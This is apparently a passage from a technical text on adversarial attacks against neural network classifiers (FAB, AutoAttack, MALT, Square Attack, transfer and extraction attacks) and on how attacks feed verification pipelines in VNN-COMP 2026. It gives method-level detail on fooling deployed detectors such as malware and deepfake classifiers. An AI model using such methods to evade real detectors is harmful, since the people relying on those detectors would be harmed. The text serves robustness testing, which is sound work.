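FGSM and PGD search for any counterexample within a given radius. Minimum-distance attacks search for the closest one, so a single run shows how the network would perform at every radius.

DeepFool, an early attack of this kind, treats the network as linear around the current point. For the l-infinity norm, it estimates the distance to the class boundary as the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the margin's gradient. For the toy network at its starting input, this is 0.5/2 = 0.25, the exact radius at which the network stops being robust. On a real network the estimate is approximate, so DeepFool moves to the estimated boundary, computes a new estimate and repeats until the class changes. The final image is often further from the original than necessary.

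The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) corrects this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, added three things to DeepFool's scheme:

- At each step FAB finds the nearest point on the estimated boundary twice, once from the current point and once from the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two. This keeps the search close to the original.
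- When it finds a counterexample, it goes 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues from there.
- At the end, it searches the line between the original and its best counterexample for a closer one.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change FAB's result, because it changes the margin and its gradient by the same factor.

Gradients help even when an attack measures distance by counting the input values it changes. This count has no useful gradient because it changes only in whole numbers, so Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth approximation and set the smallest changes to zero after each step. σ-zero fooled one robust CIFAR-10 network on every image, typically by changing 11 of the 3,072 input values. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison typically changed 16 and took 4.68 seconds per image, while σ-zero took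 0.73. Both used about 2,000 passes through the network, so σ-zero was faster because it did less work between passes.

### AutoAttack and its successors

Different attacks fail on different networks, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. Some of the four are targeted, meaning that they push the image towards one particular wrong class at a time. Melamed and her co-authors counted how often each component runs the network forwards or backwards:

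| Component | Search | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps away from the right class | 200 |
| APGD with DLR | 100 steps towards each of 9 wrong classes | 1,800 |
| FAB | 100 steps towards each of 9 wrong classes | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 random changes, without gradients | 5,000 |

AutoAttack takes a total of 9,727 passes on an image that survives all of its components, and fewer on other images because it stops once one component succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. For 13 classifiers, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

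AutoAttack selects its nine target classes by score, which can miss the class that is easiest to reach. Suppose "yield" trails "stop" by 1.5 points and "speed limit" trails it by 3.8. If changing the image closes the gap to "speed limit" four times as fast as the gap to "yield", "speed limit" is the closer target. MALT, an attack by Melamed and her co-authors, therefore divides each gap by the length of its gradient. It ranks the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes by this ratio and runs APGD on the nine with the smallest ratios. In one case, the target class that worked had only the 52nd-highest score.

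MALT's advantage over AutoAttack is almost entirely speed. It needs 1,900 passes instead of 9,727, and it ran about five times as fast on five robust networks for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs. It succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and a few more, but the extra successes lowered the accuracy under attack by at most 0.06 points.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to avoid target classes altogether. Their hybrid attack starts with cross-entropy, which gives strong gradients at first, then takes a few steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class, and finally switches to DLR. They timed several attacks on the same graphics processor, with 100 gradient steps each. The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.44%, at ε = 8/255.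 The last column divides the fall in accuracy by the running time.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Seconds | Points lost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 | 4.9 |
| APGD with DLR | 68.23% | 276 | 5.3 |
| Hybrid attack | 67.44% | 275 | 5.4 |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 | 0.8 |

The targeted attack took seven times as long as the hybrid one and lowered accuracy by another 0.15 points. On a larger network, the difference in accuracy was 0.01 points. A developer comparing many versions of a network would do better to use the hybrid attack and keep the targeted one for the final test.

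### What a gradient costs

All these attacks depend on computing gradients cheaply. In the toy network, a forward pass computes h1, h2 and m and records that both ReLUs are positive. The backward pass then starts at the margin, which rises by 1 for each unit of h1 and falls by 1 for each unit of h2. It combines these rates with the weights of the first layer:

- rate for x1 = 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0
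- rate for x2 = 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2

The backward pass reuses the rates for h1 and h2 for every input, so it goes through each weight about once, as the forward pass does. Melamed and her co-authors estimate that the two passes take about equally long. By this estimate, computing a gradient takes about as long as two forward passes, whether the network has two inputs or 150,528.

Someone who can see only the scores has to measure the rates one at a time. Raising x2 by 0.01 raises the toy network's margin from 0.50 to 0.52, so the rate is 2. This method, called finite differences, takes one query for the original input and one more for each input value. The toy network therefore needs three queries instead of two passes. A CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values needs 3,073 queries, about 1,500 times as much work as one forward and one backward pass. A hundred PGD steps on that image would take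 307,300 queries instead of 200 passes. A single gradient for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph would take 150,529 queries.

These ratios exaggerate what white-box access saves in practice, because a black-box attacker does not need to measure every rate. Many black-box attacks estimate a rough gradient from far fewer queries or use no gradient at all.

### Random search and borrowed gradients

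Square Attack, the fourth component of AutoAttack, never estimates a gradient. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes the attack as a loop that picks a square at a random position in the image, changes the pixels there by as much as the radius allows, queries the network and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. Square patches suit convolutional networks, which process an image in small local windows.

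*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports that its black-box attack sometimes succeeds more often than white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. Knowing the gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, especially when gradient masking makes it misleading. The attack is usually limited to 5,000 queries, enough to estimate only one complete gradient by finite differences for a CIFAR-10 image, or 3% of one for an ImageNet image. On ImageNet it needed between a third and a little over half as many queries as the best earlier black-box attack of its kind.

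Square Attack still uses 5,000 passes, more than AutoAttack's three white-box components combined and 25 times as many as one run of APGD. A random change helps only by chance, while a gradient gives the best direction for every pixel at once. In the linear classifier with 150,528 inputs described earlier, a signed gradient step changed the score almost 400 times as much as a random step of the same size. Square Attack improves on random steps by changing whole patches and keeping only the changes that work.

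A transfer attack, which takes its gradients from a substitute network, may need only one query per image. The price is a lower and less predictable success rate. Goodfellow and his co-authors tested this with FGSM on two MNIST networks, one with ordinary training and one that they had also trained on adversarial examples:

| Target network | Error, gradients from the target itself | Error, gradients from the other network |
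|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.4% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% | 19.6% |

Against the ordinary network, gradients from a substitute network were less than half as effective as the network's own. Against the other network, they worked slightly better than its own gradients, which suggests that a single step along its own gradient was a poor way to find its weaknesses. The query count also excludes the computation needed to train a substitute, which can easily exceed that of the attack itself.

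### A comparison from the 2026 verification contest

VNN-COMP 2026 offers a test of how much gradients help outside the usual image benchmarks. SobolBox, an entry by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, treats each network as a black box. It spreads sample points evenly over the allowed region, then searches the most promising areas with a particle swarm, in which many candidate points move towards the best ones found so far. Finally, it refines the results with a local search.

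SobolBox found 355 counterexamples in the main track and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, but these totals are not comparable because SobolBox entered only 11 of the 24 problem sets. The next table covers those 11, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. It includes SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples with plain PGD. A dash means the contest report lists no result.

| Problem set | Inputs | SobolBox | SuperSimple (PGD) | α,β-CROWN |
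|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 12 | – | 12 |
| Cersyve | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 42 | 38 | 47 |
| cGAN | 5 | 10 | – | 12 |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 203 | 662 | 662 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 49 | 34 | 50 |
| ML4ACOPF | 22–402 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400–800 | 17 | – | 17 |
| Dist Shift | 792 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 4 | – | 6 |

On these 11 sets, SobolBox found 355 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 827. Nearly all of the difference comes from SafeNLP, a set of small networks that classify sentences. Without SafeNLP, the totals are 152 and 165, so SobolBox found 92% as many. α,β-CROWN also had a graphics processor and can find counterexamples through branch and bound, so its lead is not purely due to gradients.

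SuperSimple is the fairer comparison for SobolBox because both ran on the same type of machine, without a graphics processor. On the seven sets where both have results, SuperSimple found 749 counterexamples and SobolBox found 312. Without SafeNLP, SobolBox found more, 109 to 87. Most of that lead comes from SAT ReLU, a set of networks that encode logic puzzles. The puzzles' solutions consist of zeros and ones, and SobolBox has a special search mode for such problems. SobolBox also did slightly better on ACAS Xu, where the networks have only five inputs and gradients therefore save little searching.

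On SafeNLP, PGD found all 662 counterexamples that any tool found, more than three times as many as SobolBox. The number of inputs alone doesn't explain the gap, because SafeNLP has only 30 and SobolBox did well on some sets with hundreds. The time limit probably explains much of it. SafeNLP allows 20 seconds per property, while SobolBox typically searched for about 66 seconds on ACAS Xu properties that had no counterexample. PGD needs so few passes that 20 seconds was enough.

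SobolBox did not enter any of the contest's sets based on CIFAR or TinyImageNet, so the contest does not measure how much gradients save on those standard image benchmarks.

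## Why testers assume full knowledge of the network

PGD and its relatives need the network's weights, which someone who wants to fool a deployed scanner or car may not have. Testers still usually assume an attacker who knows everything about the network. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether a network is locally robust does not depend on who knows its weights.
2. Someone who knows the weights can find any counterexample that a less informed attacker can find.
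3. Developers cannot count on keeping the weights secret.
4. The developer who tests or trains the network already has the weights.

The claim about secrecy is the easiest to dispute, but a developer who only wants to know whether the network is robust does not need that claim.

### Robustness does not depend on the attacker

Local robustness is defined for a network, an input and a radius, without reference to an attacker. For ε = 0.3, the toy network has a counterexample at (0.6, 0.2). Hiding the weights could make this counterexample harder to find but would not remove it.

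A counterexample can matter even if nobody is attacking the system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, lists worst-case behaviour as a separate reason for such tests, because random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. If a determined attacker cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that chance disturbances won't either.

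A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often chance disturbances, such as sensor noise, would cause that failure.

### Full access includes every weaker kind of access

Someone who has the weights can run the network on their own computer as often as they like. They can therefore carry out any black-box attack without a query limit, and they can also train a substitute network and try a transfer attack. As Carlini and colleagues put it, a white-box evaluation "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around". For the same network, test set and ε:

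true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks combined ≤ accuracy under the black-box attacks alone

The assumption of full knowledge concerns what the tester may know about the network. Following the gradient is only one way to use that knowledge, and a particular gradient attack can do worse than a black-box one. For example, FGSM with cross-entropy fails on the toy network when the network's scores are multiplied by 1,000. A black-box tester, who can only read the scores, would still see the margin fall from 500 to 480 when x2 drops by 0.01, and could follow that slope to the counterexample.

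Carlini et al. therefore recommend that a white-box evaluation include at least one gradient-free attack, one attack that uses only the predicted class, and one transfer attack from a similar network. A tester who runs only PGD does not make full use of white-box access. They also advise comparing the results image by image, because gradient-free attacks should almost never succeed where gradient attacks fail. If they often do, gradient masking is the likely reason.

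### How much protection secrecy gives

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and his co-authors apply this principle to neural networks. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out from queries. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but an attacker can recover a fixed random vector added to every output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

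A network's weights are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. Replacing them means training the network again, and the new network may share many of the old one's counterexamples. Querying a network also reveals information about the weights.

Some networks have public weights. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that Gmail identified file types with a network whose exact weights Google had published, and they could fool it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. Partial disclosure is more common. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 7.7% said their model was publicly available, but 48.1% had started from someone else's model and trained it further on their own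 data. An attacker may be able to get the same starting model.

#### Transfer from substitute networks

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) provide the best recent evidence on how much a shared starting model helps attacks transfer between networks. They trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated images of faces, varying the architecture, starting model and training data. They then altered 2,000 fake images by up to 8/255 per pixel so that one detector would accept them as real, and tested the altered images on the others.

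The attacks were a version of AutoAttack and a margin-loss attack that averages over ten randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image at each step. The averaging makes the attack depend less on the details of one network. The table shows the average share of originally detected fakes that got past the target after the attack.

| What the attacker has | AutoAttack | Margin attack with averaging | Either attack |
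|---|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | 99.78% | 99.96% | – |
| One other detector | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| The best choice among dissimilar detectors | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| The best choice among all other detectors | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

"Dissimilar" detectors have a different architecture from the target and were not trained on its full set of fakes. Under the experiment's rules, each target had 30 or 40 of them, so the 64.48% comes from picking the best of 60 or 80 altered versions of each image. A real attacker could do this only by trying the versions on the target. Mamede and colleagues therefore treat the figure as an upper bound, although trying every version would take fewer than 100 queries per image.

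With other differences held constant, using the same type of starting model for the attacker's network and the target raised the success rate by 9 percentage points for AutoAttack and 21 for the averaging attack. Anyone who relies on secrecy is therefore more vulnerable if they fine-tune a public model.

Results for ordinary photographs depend just as much on the choice of attack. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to compute changes of up to 16/255. PGD without a random start fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, but it fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. GRA, an attack designed to transfer, reached 97.5%, 84.6% and 46.3% on the same three networks. A developer who had tried only PGD might have concluded that hiding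 the weights was enough.

Hiding details other than the weights achieves very little. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) studied whether developers benefit from hiding that their network has a defence against attacks. They compared nine transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and used game theory to work out each side's best strategy. Hiding the defence lowered the attacker's success by at most 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, hiding it made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered success by 0.18 points on ImageNet. The attacker never knew the weights in these experiments, so they do not measure how much hiding the weights helps.

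#### Recovering the weights from queries

Model extraction goes further than transfer. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) aims to recover an equivalent network, one that gives the same output as the original for every input. An equivalent network has the same counterexamples, so a white-box attack on the copy is as effective as one on the original.

In the toy network, someone who can query the margin but cannot see inside the network can still infer a ReLU's weights. Using finite differences, they measure a gradient of (0, 2) at (0.6, 0.5) and (1, 1) at (0.6, 0.7), so a ReLU must have switched between the two points. The difference between the gradients, (1, −1), gives the weights of h2 up to a sign and a scale factor. The slope changes at x2 = 0.6, which shows that the unit has no constant term. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used such switching points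 in 2020 to recover ReLU networks layer by layer.

Later work considers attackers who see only the predicted class. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues designed a method to recover a network in polynomial time under this restriction, but *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) cites a paper that casts doubt on whether it does. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

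Extraction is a weaker argument against relying on secrecy than transfer is, because it usually needs many carefully chosen queries. According to Grosse and colleagues, 35 of 40 papers on stealing models needed at least 100 queries, and only about 29% of the people they surveyed said outsiders could make that many. A camera inside a car may not accept queries from outsiders.

Hiding the weights generally makes attacks harder, often much harder. But the developer cannot know which substitute model an attacker will use, so it is difficult to predict how much hiding the weights will help.

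### The developer already has the weights

A developer already has full access to the network. Testing it as an outsider would mean discarding the gradient and then using thousands of queries to recover part of it.

Simulating an outsider's attack would also mean guessing what the outsider knows. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that nobody can test every transfer attack from every possible substitute network, and proposes testing a sample of substitutes, some similar to the target and some not. The choice of substitutes can skew the results either way. Mamede and his co-authors found that testing with a single substitute can miss most of a network's weaknesses, while *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual tests with one substitute can overstate how well attacks transfer. White-box testing doesn't require choosing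 a substitute.

Some testers do not have full knowledge of the network. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, or an outside assessor without the manufacturer's cooperation, may only be able to submit images and read the results. In that case they have to use black-box attacks, and a failed black-box attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed white-box attack, which the manufacturer could run.

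### The objection that real attackers lack the weights

Many researchers consider the white-box attacker unrealistic. Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that black-box attacks are more relevant to driving because outsiders generally cannot access the systems. Fenaux and colleagues make the same point about most deployed models. They regard transfer attacks as the most realistic threat because they require neither the weights nor repeated queries.

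A white-box attacker needs access to the model and a way to submit altered inputs. In the survey by Grosse and her co-authors, outsiders had both in only 4.1% of cases. They could submit altered inputs, with or without access to the model, in 34.6%. The survey covered only access that companies grant, so it does not count stolen weights or copies of a public model that a company built on. It is also from 2023, and about a quarter of the participants skipped some of the questions about access.

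Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, doubt that real attackers use gradient-based methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and some of the others used tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of the field. Still, Apruzzese and colleagues say they "cannot prove it (yet)" either way. The absence of reports is also weak evidence, because victims may not recognise an adversarial example or may keep quiet about it.

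An attacker also needs a way to deliver the altered input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that an intruder who controls the data stream and has the exact model could change the prediction directly. It describes changes to physical objects as more realistic, and these can use white-box or black-box methods. The ability to alter the input is therefore separate from knowledge of the weights.

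The objection is right about risk. A white-box attack's success on 99% of images does not mean that 99% of real attacks would succeed, or that anyone will try. But black-box research may be unrealistic too. Of the 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and her co-authors reviewed, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of the survey's participants reported allowing a number in that range.

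### Which decisions need which answer

How likely an attack is and whether a network is robust are separate questions, and a decision may depend on either or both. Carlini and his co-authors write that evaluating a spam filter against outside attackers is very different from measuring the worst-case behavior of a self-driving car's vision system.

| Decision | What the developer needs to know | Suitable evidence |
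|---|---|---|
| Whether to claim local robustness | Whether a counterexample exists | A proof, or a white-box attack that refutes the claim |
| Which of two networks is more robust | How often each has a counterexample | Proofs and the strongest attacks, with full access to both |
| Whether to limit queries | What outsiders can do, and at what cost | Black-box and transfer attacks on the whole system |
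| Whether to publish the weights | How much this would help attackers | The gap between white-box and black-box success |
| Whether to give up clean accuracy for robustness | Both the network's weaknesses and the likely attacks | Attack results, plus the frequency and harm of real attacks |

A proof of robustness doesn't show that a network is secure, because a real attacker can use inputs outside the range the proof covers. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that research on proofs has neglected this gap between guarantees and practice.

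Defending a network can make it less accurate on unaltered images, so the likelihood of an attack can matter a great deal. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Fenaux and his co-authors, ordinary networks misclassified 6.0% of unaltered images, and defended networks 12.3%. Under transfer attacks from a substitute of the same kind as the target, average error rates were 77.4% for ordinary networks and 21.3% for defended ones. The defence adds 6.3 percentage points of error on unaltered images and removes 56.1 on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, it reduces total harm only when attackers have altered more than about 10% of the images. If an error on an attacked image does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.11%, or one image in 900. These thresholds are rough because they compare averages over different sets of networks. Even with exact error rates, a developer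 would still need to estimate how common attacks are to decide whether the defence is worthwhile.

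## Attacks as the first stage of a verifier

Developers who have a network's weights can both attack and verify it. Many verifiers begin with a short attack and try to prove robustness only if the attack fails.

### Attack, then bound, then split

The usual order is:

1. Search the box with an attack such as PGD. If it finds a point with a margin of zero or less, report the counterexample and stop.
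2. Otherwise, compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, report a proof and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem into cases and repeat the process on each one, until every case has a positive bound, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The toy network finishes at a different step for each of three radii:

| ε | Lowest margin FGSM finds | Lower bound before splitting | Result |
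|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 (interval bound) | Proved at step 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 (linear bound) | Proved at step 3, after one split |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | Not needed | Counterexample at step 1 |

If the verifier skipped the attack at ε = 0.3, it would get an inconclusive linear bound of −0.35 and have to keep searching for a counterexample that FGSM finds in one step.

Ladner and colleagues describe several entries in VNN-COMP 2026 that vary this order. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of sample inputs. It then tries a loose approximation of the network's outputs, a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis. Agate, by David Shriver, runs an attack and a branch-and-bound search in parallel.

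### Attacks inside branch and bound

Attacks remain useful after the verifier starts splitting the problem. *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Jaeckle, 2022) describes the standard algorithm, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the minimum margin for each subproblem. The upper bound is the actual margin at some allowed input. If that input is a counterexample, the whole search ends.

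Jaeckle notes that most of the computing time goes into the lower bounds. An upper bound takes only one run of the network, so a verifier can try an input or two in every subproblem without adding much computing time.

A verifier can often use the lower bound to choose which input to try. For ε = 0.3, the toy network's linear bound is lowest at the corner (0.3, 0.2). The bound there is −0.35, which is inconclusive, but running the network at that corner gives a true margin of −0.1, so the verifier has found a counterexample without any gradient steps. A verifier that splits the input ranges can also run PGD separately in each smaller box. This forces the attack to search regions that it would otherwise have left while converging to the same unsuccessful point.

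#### Which subproblem to open first

The order in which a verifier examines its subproblems matters mainly when a counterexample exists. To prove robustness, the verifier has to rule out a counterexample in every subproblem, so for a given set of splits the order does not change the total work. But it can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. If one of 1,000 open subproblems contains a counterexample, a verifier that examines them in random order will go through about 500 on average before it reaches it.

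In 2021, Xingwu Guo and colleagues proposed "eager falsification", which starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. In a classifier, for instance, each wrong class can be a separate subproblem, and the verifier can begin with the class that seems easiest to reach. ACT, a University of New South Wales entry in the 2026 contest, draws on this idea.

#### When the minimum itself matters

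Sometimes a developer wants to know the lowest margin, not just whether it is positive. A failed attack still helps, because the margin it reaches is an upper bound on the minimum. In the toy network at ε = 0.2, FGSM reaches a margin of 0.1, so the minimum is at most 0.1. Branch and bound splits the box into two cases with lower bounds of 0.2 and 0.1. The verifier can discard the first case immediately, because every margin in it is higher than the one FGSM found. The second case's lower bound equals FGSM's margin, so the minimum is exactly 0.1.

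An attack can also speed up the search for the nearest counterexample. *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this with a MILP solver. The method first runs PGD to find a counterexample. The nearest counterexample can't be further away than the one PGD found, so the solver only has to search within that distance. Fewer ReLUs can switch in this smaller box, so the solver needs fewer binary variables. In the paper's worked example, three units needed only one binary variable.

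Zhu et al. report that their tool was up to 69 times as fast as three other complete verifiers. Their approach doesn't help determine whether the network is robust at a fixed ε, because a PGD counterexample within ε already proves that it isn't. By default, the tool considers only the highest-scoring wrong class, but the MALT experiments showed that another class may have a closer counterexample.

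### How far the simplest pipeline gets

SuperSimple runs only the first two steps of the pipeline, PGD and linear bounds. Konstantin Kaulen entered it in the 2026 contest to show how much an ordinary user could achieve without a specialised tool.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, 85% as many as the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN. It found only 27% as many proofs. Both percentages are affected by missing results, because the contest has results for SuperSimple on only 16 of the 24 problem sets. One set, SafeNLP, accounts for 662 of each tool's counterexamples. The next table adjusts for the missing results and for SafeNLP's large share. Its last row combines four sets of image classifiers: Kaulen's own set, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CORA, which includes MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

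| Problem sets | Counterexamples, SuperSimple vs α,β-CROWN | Ratio | Proofs, SuperSimple vs α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 1,007 vs 1,182 | 85% | 544 vs 1,982 | 27% |
| The 16 with results for SuperSimple | 1,007 vs 1,087 | 93% | 544 vs 1,607 | 34% |
| The same 16 without SafeNLP | 345 vs 425 | 81% | 383 vs 1,189 | 32% |
| Four image sets | 205 vs 209 | 98% | 21 vs 318 | 7% |

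In every row, the gap is much larger for proofs than for counterexamples. On the image sets, plain PGD without a GPU found nearly as many counterexamples as the best verifier, but simple bounds proved almost nothing. The 7% somewhat understates SuperSimple's performance, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude properties with easy proofs.

On the 16 shared sets, SuperSimple found 80 fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. SoundnessBench, which was built to hide counterexamples from attacks like PGD, accounts for 45 of these, the logic puzzles in SAT ReLU for 16, and the other 14 sets for only 19. The comparison can't show how many counterexamples both tools missed.

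SuperSimple also gave 14 incorrect answers, all on SAT ReLU. At least 13 were on problems that do have a counterexample, so in each of these SuperSimple must have either reported a false property as proved or submitted an invalid counterexample. The 14 answers do not count towards its 1,007 counterexamples or 544 proofs, but they did lower its score. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. SuperSimple earned 650 points for its 65 correct answers on SAT ReLU and lost 2,100 for the errors, which left it with a score of zero for the set.

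### How a counterexample settles a dispute

The right answers to most of the contest's problems aren't known in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that claims a counterexample. They count its answer as correct if it produces a valid counterexample and as incorrect if it doesn't. Kaulen and colleagues applied the same rule in 2025.

This may seem to favour tools that claim proofs, but the organisers can check a counterexample with a single run of the network, while a branch-and-bound proof may involve millions of cases. The contest does not yet require tools to submit proofs that another program can check, but Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal.

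Under this rule, a last-minute bug that corrupted Agate's submitted counterexamples left it with 955 incorrect results, 661 of them on SafeNLP, and a total score of zero. Its attack may well have found real counterexamples, but the organisers could judge only the inputs they received.

The tolerance for rounding errors that the organisers allowed before 2026 could undermine even this simple check. Suppose a verifier proves the toy network robust at ε = 0.24999, where the lowest allowed x2 is 0.25001 and the lowest margin is 0.00002. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a rival could submit the input (0.6, 0.24995), where the margin is −0.0001, and both the proof and the counterexample would count as correct.

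The organisers now check each counterexample in three steps:

1. They test whether the input lies in the allowed region, with no tolerance.
2. They run the network on that input in a fixed software environment on an ordinary processor. They ignore whatever output the tool reported.
3. They compare the result with the property.

If the result violates the property exactly, the organisers penalise any tool that claimed a proof. If the output falls just short of a violation, they still award points to the tool that reported it, because that tool's software may have rounded differently, but they do not penalise tools that claimed a proof.

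Under these rules, the organisers would reject the input (0.6, 0.24995) at the first step. But the reference software also rounds, so the fixed environment makes the verdict reproducible but does not establish what the network would output without rounding.

### How attacks shape the test problems

People who propose problems for the contest also use attacks, mostly to remove easy cases. The α,β-CROWN team built the vision-transformer set from CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 1/255. They ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, which is up to 100,000 gradient steps per image, or about 200,000 passes through the network. They excluded every image on which PGD found a counterexample, as well as images for which simple linear bounds gave a proof, and kept 100 images for each of two networks.

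No tool in the contest found a counterexample on this set. Attacking first therefore wastes time here, and the set tests only a tool's ability to find proofs. The filter also removes the best way to catch a false proof, as the team warns.

In the 2026 results, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no other tool proved more. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. On Dist Shift, a set of digit classifiers, ACT answered incorrectly on seven of the eight problems that have a counterexample. ACT may have a method that works unusually well on transformers, or it may have a bug. The organisers had no counterexamples to contradict its transformer claims, so they gave it full marks for those problems.

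For CIFAR-100, the same team instead kept some problems with known counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to expose verifiers that wrongly report a property as proved.

Filtering with a weaker attack misses some counterexamples. ML4ACOPF is a set of networks that help to plan power grids. Its allowed changes and safety thresholds were adjusted until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded easily. SuperSimple's PGD found no counterexamples in this set, but α,β-CROWN found six.

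Because of this selection, the share of contest problems that have a counterexample is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed on a developer's own test set. The time the attack saves depends heavily on that share.

### How much time an attack saves

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, timed verification with and without an initial attack stage on 512 MNIST images with ε = 0.1. Optimised linear bounds alone averaged 1.21 seconds per image. When FGSM and an iterative version of it ran first, the average fell to 0.22 seconds, with 0.08 spent on the attacks and 0.14 on the bounds. The attacks found counterexamples for 40% of the images.

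Skipping 40% of the images could cut the average time from 1.21 seconds per image to the reported 0.14 only if the images with counterexamples were much slower to bound than the rest, at about 2.7 seconds each against 0.23. If every image took 1.21 seconds to bound, skipping 40% of them would reduce the average only to 0.73. Images with counterexamples could be slower because a program that tightens its bounds step by step can stop early when it finds a proof, and no proof exists for these images. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report separate times for the two groups.

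Their robustness results have a more serious problem. For one MNIST network, the share of images with a proof rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. This cannot happen with a fixed network and fixed test images, because a proof for the larger box also covers the smaller box inside it. Even if they drew a new random sample of 512 images for each radius, chance would explain a difference of only a few percentage points. The timings don't depend on these percentages, but they come from the same software, so they only roughly indicate how much time attacking first can save.

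A simple calculation shows when the attack is worth running. Let a be the average time for the attack, v the time for a proof attempt, and p the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Assume that a proof attempt takes equally long whether or not a counterexample exists. Then:

average time with the attack = a + (1 − p) · v

The attack saves time if a is less than p · v, which is easy to achieve when proofs are slow. If a proof attempt takes 1,000 seconds, a one-second attack saves time as long as it succeeds on more than one image in a thousand. But the total time can't fall below (1 − p) · v, however fast the attack is. With p at 40%, the pipeline can be at most 1.67 times as fast as proof attempts alone.

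When a network is robust, p is small, so attacking first saves little. For Kaulen's narrower CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN refuted robustness on about 13% of the images that the network classifies correctly. Even an attack that found all these counterexamples instantly would avoid only about 13% of the verifier's proof attempts.

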